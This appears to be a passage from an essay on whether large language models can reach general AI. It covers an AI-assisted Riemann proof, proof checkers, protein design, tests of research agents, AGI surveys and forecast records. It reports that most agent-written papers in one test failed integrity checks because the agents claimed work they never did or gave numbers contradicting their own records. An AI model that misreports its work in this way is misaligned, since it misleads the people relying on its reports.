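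It is harder to say whether the proof contains new ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis because a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between areas. If he was right, the proof must contain one of these, even if no one can explain it well yet. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't fully prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves out the proof of one essential bound. Marcus is therefore right that the proof has taught mathematicians little so far, though they have had only two weeks to study it.

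His main argument is about Lean and Mathlib. Mathlib took several years and hundreds of people or more to build, and he doubts that it is much use in biology, business or robotics. Medicine has nothing like it. The shorter proof strengthens this point in one way, because it relies on a library about 25 times its length. But Lean didn't produce the chain of theta lifts. A person or a model has to propose the steps, and Lean can reject the bad ones.

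Marcus's last comparison is with Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. People wrote that it would change the world, and he says it didn't, because its brute force worked only for a special purpose. This is unfair as a description of the two systems, because Deep Blue could only play chess, but Marcus could answer that he is comparing methods. Deep Blue's search worked because chess has exact rules, and he thinks whatever Alpöge and Claude did may work only where a program like Lean can check the results.

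Marcus was more cautious in October, when OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical results at once. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, he wrote that the system behind them might be a real step toward AGI, or might be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever" (Marcus, 2026). He said nobody outside OpenAI could tell which, because the company hadn't disclosed how the system worked or how often it failed. The system solved about 70% of the problems if OpenAI tried 1,000, but less than 1% if it tried 100,000.

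### Yudkowsky's reading

Yudkowsky reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He thinks this includes making better AI. He compares the situation to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. Nobody can make a bomb from that uranium yet, but the same process might soon enrich it enough.

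Williams says it was reasonable to suspect that AI's earlier results came from solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He attributes this reputation partly to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which imagines an AI that is told to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into a computer to do it.

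Yudkowsky is probably right that the methods will work on many things besides mathematics. But "anything you can definitely test" includes things whose tests are much slower and less reliable than checking a proof. The proof checker Nanoda can recheck a 17-million-line proof in half an hour and will give the same result every time. Testing a new way of training large models can take weeks and cost a lot of money, and the result depends partly on luck.

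In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and the best one achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The results are early and cover only one technique, but AI doesn't always do well at a task just because its results can be clearly tested.

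### Why a checker makes such a difference

Reinforcement learning rewards the answers that pass. Suppose a fraction p of a model's attempts at some problem are right. A judge accepts all of these, but is also fooled by a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

P(right | accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The rate at which a judge is fooled, f, is practically zero for a proof checker but higher for a person or an AI model grading essays. The table shows what happens when f is 5%.

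| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right, with a perfect checker | With a judge fooled 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 90% |
| 1% | 100% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2% |

The fallible judge is good enough for easy problems. On the hardest ones, 98% of its rewards go to wrong answers that look right, so training mostly teaches the model to produce such answers. With a perfect checker, the model can still learn reliably from a single success in a thousand attempts.

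A checker helps in the same way after training, because a company can run thousands of agents on a problem and keep whatever passes. The Riemann proof is therefore better evidence of what Claude can do than of how reliably it does it. Even if 99 of every 100 steps Claude tried had been wrong, Lean would have rejected them and the finished proof would look the same. Someone who asks for advice on a merger has no such checker to filter out the bad answers.

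Even in mathematics, Lean checks only whether a proof is valid. It can't tell whether the theorem was worth proving.

### Proteins: testable, but slowly

Marcus expected Lean and Mathlib to be of little use in biology, among other fields. Four days after the Riemann announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. No formal checker like Lean exists for proteins, but a laboratory can measure whether one protein binds to another.

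In the first experiment described in 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. For one target, a receptor called IL-7Rα, the model proposed two ways the proteins could fit together, then wrote and ran code to look for suitable shapes. Specialised biology models filled in the amino acids and chose which designs to test. The second experiment was easier in one respect, since the models only had to rewrite parts of antibodies that already worked.

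| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies, a small kind of antibody | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| New fragments of five antibodies used as medicines | 272 | 179 (66%) |

RFdiffusion, a program built for designing proteins, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper. That figure comes from a separate experiment, so it is only roughly comparable with 11%. In a computer test of designing proteins around a required structural feature, OpenAI's newest internal model met the standard 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%, but no laboratory has confirmed those designs.

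This result is evidence that LLMs can do scientific work outside mathematics and programming. It doesn't show that the models succeeded because of their skill at proofs, since they may have learned a lot about proteins in training. A protein that binds to its target also needs much more work before it could become a medicine. And a laboratory can test binding and get a clear answer, so the result fits Yudkowsky's prediction and is weak evidence about work that has no such test.

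### Work that no machine can grade

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take AI seriously as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they say most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results, where progress has been fastest.

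Kapoor and his team therefore looked for a way to grade research that has no answer key. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes their solution, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each paper's authors then graded what the agent wrote. They had just spent months on the same question, so a paper that only looked good would probably not impress them.

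Nature Portfolio's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports on an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, that had six days and $3,000 of computing for each of two papers. One task was to find a precise way of controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other was to build a fault detector for a type of neural network. The agent carried out hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, wrote a decent survey of earlier work, and caught some of its own made-up claims. But the authors gave the papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

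The agent settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when its method failed. It reviewed its own work too leniently and kept shrinking its conclusions until they meant very little. It also left much of its time and computing power unused. Some experts blamed the harness and thought tighter controls would fix part of the problem. They may be right, given how much harnesses mattered in ARC-AGI-3. The team is still improving its harness.

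Two papers are a small sample, and the model is no longer among the best. The results show a gap between engineering and research, but showing that the gap is growing would take repeated tests with newer models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a larger test, in the natural sciences. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied a direction for follow-up research from their own unpublished work, and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. The subjects included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine leading AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions.

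That standard is strict, since a paper with an 80% chance of meeting each of ten conditions would meet all ten only about 11% of the time. But at that rate about 14 of the 135 papers should have passed, so the agents must have been doing worse than that. More troubling, 114 papers (84%) failed the integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Lean would catch a false claim to have proved a lemma, because the claim alone doesn't make the code compile.

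Such tests are hard to run well. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which sets out the method Kapoor's team follows, found that almost every published test of this type lacked something important, such as a record of when people stepped in to help. Outsiders have no such record for the Riemann proof, only Alpöge's account of how much he contributed.

### What this does to the case against LLMs

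None of this contradicts the narrow claim, because none of these results came from a bigger text predictor alone. Whatever Claude learned in pretraining, the proof also depended on a checker, a library and a mathematician, and the protein designs depended on code and specialised models.

The proof doesn't refute the broad claim either, since a system that needs Alpöge's guidance isn't AGI. It does refute a popular argument for that claim, that an LLM can only repeat what people have already written. Scott Aaronson mocked this idea in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and had to add a note for readers who thought he was insulting the model. A critic can still say that Claude combined known ideas, but human mathematicians do that too, and none had managed this combination in 167 years.

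Other reasons for the broad claim hold up better. The proof has no bearing on LeCun's argument about robots or on Sutton's complaint that the weights never change. It does weaken Marcus's theory that neural networks are unreliable on unfamiliar problems, because new mathematics is about as unfamiliar as problems get. But Lean filters out failed attempts, so the theory could still be largely right about reliability, and the 114 papers that failed the integrity check suggest that it is.

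Few jobs have anything like a proof checker to verify the work. Williams considers it possible that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Such a system would not meet OpenAI's economic definition. The evidence from open-ended research is consistent with this outcome, but also with one in which AI improves at open-ended work a year or two later than at mathematics, as developers find better ways to grade it.

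If LLMs can find proofs that people couldn't, they may also help with the mathematics behind whatever replaces them, which somewhat weakens the claim that they are a detour on the way to general AI. But developing a new kind of AI would also require choosing a promising idea and dropping it when it fails, and Kapoor's agent was worst at that.

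## What surveys found and how past predictions fared

Articles that doubt LLMs often cite a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The result supports that narrow claim, but many headlines made a much stronger one. Past predictions don't clearly favour either side. People who forecast AGI by the end of 2025 were wrong, but LeCun was also wrong about something he said LLMs would never learn, and forecasters expected the proof of the Riemann hypothesis 33 years too late.

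### What the 76% answered

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey in March 2025 as part of a report by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. According to the report, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

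The 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could skip topics. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. Most of the percentages in the chapter on ethics fit a total of 160 people. If 160 people also answered the AGI question, the usual margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 160) ≈ 0.07

or seven points either way, which leaves a large majority. A bigger worry is that people who choose to answer questions about AGI may not think like their colleagues, and it is hard to guess in which direction they differ.

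The answer supports the narrow claim, since building a bigger text predictor is one way to scale up a current approach. It gives little support to the broad claim, because the question was only about scaling. Hassabis, for example, thinks AGI needs another breakthrough or two, so he could answer "unlikely" and still keep building Gemini. The answer also doesn't favour LeCun's alternative over LLMs, because "current AI approaches" could include JEPA, and it gives no evidence that LLMs have delayed AGI.

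Other answers give the critics more support. In one, 61.8% of respondents said a system with human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, which is close to Marcus's view. But it is unclear how to measure whether a system is half symbolic. For example, Schema, which played the ARC-AGI-3 games, consists of a huge neural network and a program of a few thousand lines that the network wrote. Of those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, as LeCun would.

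### How the survey became a verdict on LLMs

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* changed the question, reporting that 76% doubted that scaling up "large language models" would lead to general AI. Other outlets got the question right in the text but wrong in the headline. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* says in its text that the question was about existing AI systems. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* also quotes the question correctly, but its headline ends with "Into a Dead End".

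The headline's "dead end" is a different claim from the one the researchers agreed with, because an approach that can't reach AGI alone may still be part of the way there. Someone who expects AGI to be an LLM plus one new invention would answer "unlikely" to the survey question and still reject the headline.

*Are giant LLMs a dead end?*, a post on a site for programmers, departs furthest from the original. It describes a "Delphi study", in which experts normally answer in several rounds and see one another's replies. It calls the respondents "leading AGI researchers" and says that 76% of them no longer believe models like ChatGPT will contribute meaningfully to superintelligence. That is the detour claim, which the survey question did not cover.

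According to *Roadmap to AGI*, Marcus cites a survey in which 84% of AI researchers said that LLMs alone won't be enough. But the 84% in the AAAI survey said that neural networks alone won't be enough, so the result counts against JEPA, which is also a neural network, as much as against LLMs.

These are examples of the naming charge, but journalists weren't the only people to read the survey this way. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI report, said that models must "truly understand, not just predict" to get near AGI. That sounds like a complaint about LLMs, and it goes beyond what respondents were asked. Fortune (2025) was closer when it said that most academics in the field appeared to back LeCun, and it quoted him making only the narrow claim. On LessWrong, van der Weij summarized the survey accurately in one sentence.

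### What researchers said in 2026

The best recent survey of opinion about AGI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks the same experts about AI. It also asks superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May. It reports no question about LLMs, so we can't tell from it whether the 76% has changed.

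Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI is a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. It can cost at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

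The post summarises this as a median forecast of AGI by 2050, but the date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Combining the two answers gives roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

so the typical expert seems to put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, and by 2039 at about 20%. (This is rough, because the medians may come from different people.)

Experts came to expect more from AI. In summer 2025, 38% of those who took both surveys thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity, by 2040. Nine months later, 53% did. Even so, some of their new forecasts soon looked as if they might be too low. Panelists predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published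 a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that a different survey had found more than half of the AI researchers it questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. In the AAAI survey, seven in ten had opposed halting AGI research for the sake of safety, according to TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough*. The two results don't necessarily show a reversal, since a person can want slower development and still oppose a halt.

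*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey published in 2026, with 4,260 usable responses. It collected them in June and July 2024, before the first reasoning models came out. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask researchers for predictions, because such surveys treat researchers as if they had special access to the future. A 2023 survey is good evidence for this objection. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). They gave the same chance of every occupation being fully automated by 2116. A machine that does every task better could do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording. O'Donovan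 and colleagues cite the AAAI survey as a better kind, but its question about scaling also asks for a prediction.

### Predictions that have come due

A fair comparison requires the same selection rule for both sides, so the table includes only predictions that are public, specific and possible to assess now. That excludes some famous remarks. Marcus titled a 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" and told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, but the claim is hard to check without a date or a measurement. Altman's statement, quoted in Fortune, that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view" is also hard to check.

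The rule also leaves out the newest bold forecast. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post, points out that it is the only prediction on the list whose key term has no definition, so nobody will know how to score it. Benaich did score his ten predictions from the previous year, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

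Several rows in the table concern the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics with a prize of $1 million each. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them. The forecasts come from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, from the first report on the expert panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and from a betting market, Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*

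| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome by 5 December 2026 | Depends on a definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", will never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table | Wrong | Partly, on "learn" |
| Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4 will still make foolish mistakes and invent facts, and won't be AGI | Right | Hardly |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | Wrong | Partly, on "smarter" |
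| Marcus, April 2024 | Offers Musk a $1 million bet that this won't happen by the end of 2025 | Right, but Musk didn't accept | Partly, on "smarter" |
| Altman, November 2024 | Asked what excites him about 2025: "AGI. Excited for that." | Wrong, if he meant it | Yes |
| Amodei, quoted in March 2025 | AGI "could come as early as 2026" | Hasn't come on a strict definition | Yes |
| Marcus, late 2025 | AGI before 2027 "now seems remote" | Right so far on a strict definition | Yes |
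| Metaculus, about November 2025 | Median date for the Riemann hypothesis: December 2059 | Proved in November 2026 | No |
| Metaculus, about November 2025 | Median date for an AI to solve a Millennium Problem independently: June 2035 | Not yet | Yes, on "independently" |
| Expert panel, 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040 | Happened | Hardly |
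| Manifold, about April 2026 | 29% chance that AI solves one of 129 listed conjectures before 2027 | Happened, if the AI "found" the proof | Yes |

LeCun gave the example of the table to Lex Fridman, in an earlier interview than the one about the child's eyes, and said that no text in the world explained it. GPT-4 could answer the question a little over a year later. LLMs also get it right with a mug on a tray or a cat on a rug, so they haven't just memorised the interview, which itself explains what happens to the object. Answering a question about a table may still be different from foreseeing what a real one will do, but LeCun's prediction was about what text contains, and he was too confident about that.

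Marcus has a good record of predicting the next few years, but his lists of failures are harder to judge. Current models can count the frogs on the log, which GPT-2 couldn't do. Marcus doesn't consider this a failed prediction, because he expected the kind of mistake to continue, not that particular one. This is fair, and LLMs do still make mistakes. But it is a safe prediction, since any system that answers billions of questions will get some of them wrong. His predictions would be more informative if he named the next failures in advance and said how common they would be.

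His formal bets come closer to that, although none has been settled. One, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, runs until the end of 2027. It lists ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight. One of the tasks, turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, looks much closer to being achieved than it did when they made the bet.

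On the other side, the forecasts for 2025 clearly failed. GPT-5, released that August, scored 57% on the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. Altman may not have been making a forecast, though. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, a forum discussion of an essay by Marcus, one reader quotes Altman's words from a video and another insists that he was joking. Amodei was serious but said "could", so if 2026 ends without AGI, he can still say that it could have come. By the expert panel's definition, AGI has not arrived yet, since OpenAI's own agents complete only about half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they are given.

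### The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

Forecasters did worst on the Riemann hypothesis. A year before Alpöge and Claude proved it, the median forecast on Metaculus was December 2059. Only 21 people had made forecasts, so that median is not very reliable. A larger group of 61 had predicted when anyone, human or machine, would solve the next Millennium Problem. Their median was September 2031, and they gave only a 25% chance that it would happen before October 2028.

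The 2035 date comes from a different question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which requires the AI to work on its own and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. The median forecast has been June 2035 at one time and December 2035 at another. The Riemann proof doesn't meet these conditions, because Alpöge guided it and no journal has published it, so the question is still open. The expert panel's forecast is settled, because what Claude did counts as "substantially assist" on almost any reading.

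A common way to mark a forecast is the Brier score, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

B = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. The median expert's forecast of 60% scores 0.16, but experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least 81%, which scores 0.04 or less, and another quarter gave 30% or less, which scores at least 0.49. The first group did better, but we can't tell from one event whether they understood AI better or are just optimistic about everything. An earlier Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, covered the period before July 2025. Users gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen.

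People can also mistake an expert's correct judgment about a mathematical method for a forecast. The related result that Claude found in August raised the known minimum share of zeros on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American quoted an expert who saw "no pathway" from those approaches to the full result. That remark was about the approaches, not about what AI would do next, so the proof three months later doesn't refute it.

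### From missed dates to what is possible

Predictions about dates say surprisingly little about whether LLMs can become AGI at all. Let p be the probability you gave, some years ago, to LLMs being able to become AGI. Let q be the probability that, if they can, it would have happened by now. After seeing that it hasn't, you should lower p to

p′ = p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

Suppose p was 50%. Someone who thought AGI would take decades might have put q at 10%, and should now lower p to 47%. Someone who was 80% sure that AGI would have arrived by now if it was possible should lower p to 17%. So the missed dates should matter much more to people who believed them than to people who expected a long wait.

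For the same reason, Marcus's correct predictions about dates are weak evidence for his theory. A person who bet every year from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 to 2025 that AGI would not arrive that year would have won all 70 bets without knowing anything about neural networks.

Accurate near-term forecasts don't guarantee accurate forecasts of AGI either. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who forecast AI progress for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated how fast companies' revenue would grow. Their median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy is some reason to take that date seriously, but predicting a benchmark score a year ahead is much easier than predicting AGI. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says, nobody has a track record on AGI itself.

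A claim that LLMs will *never* do something is different, because one success refutes it. LeCun's example of the table was refuted this way. It was only one example, though, and text may still lack other things, such as how hard to grip a wet plate. Each failed example should still make us trust the theory behind it a little less, especially if the person defending the theory thought the example was obvious.

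Marcus's bet with Brundage won't settle the matter either. Brundage wins if AI does eight hard things by the end of 2027, but the AI that does them may include much more than an LLM. If Marcus wins, AI might still do them in 2028.
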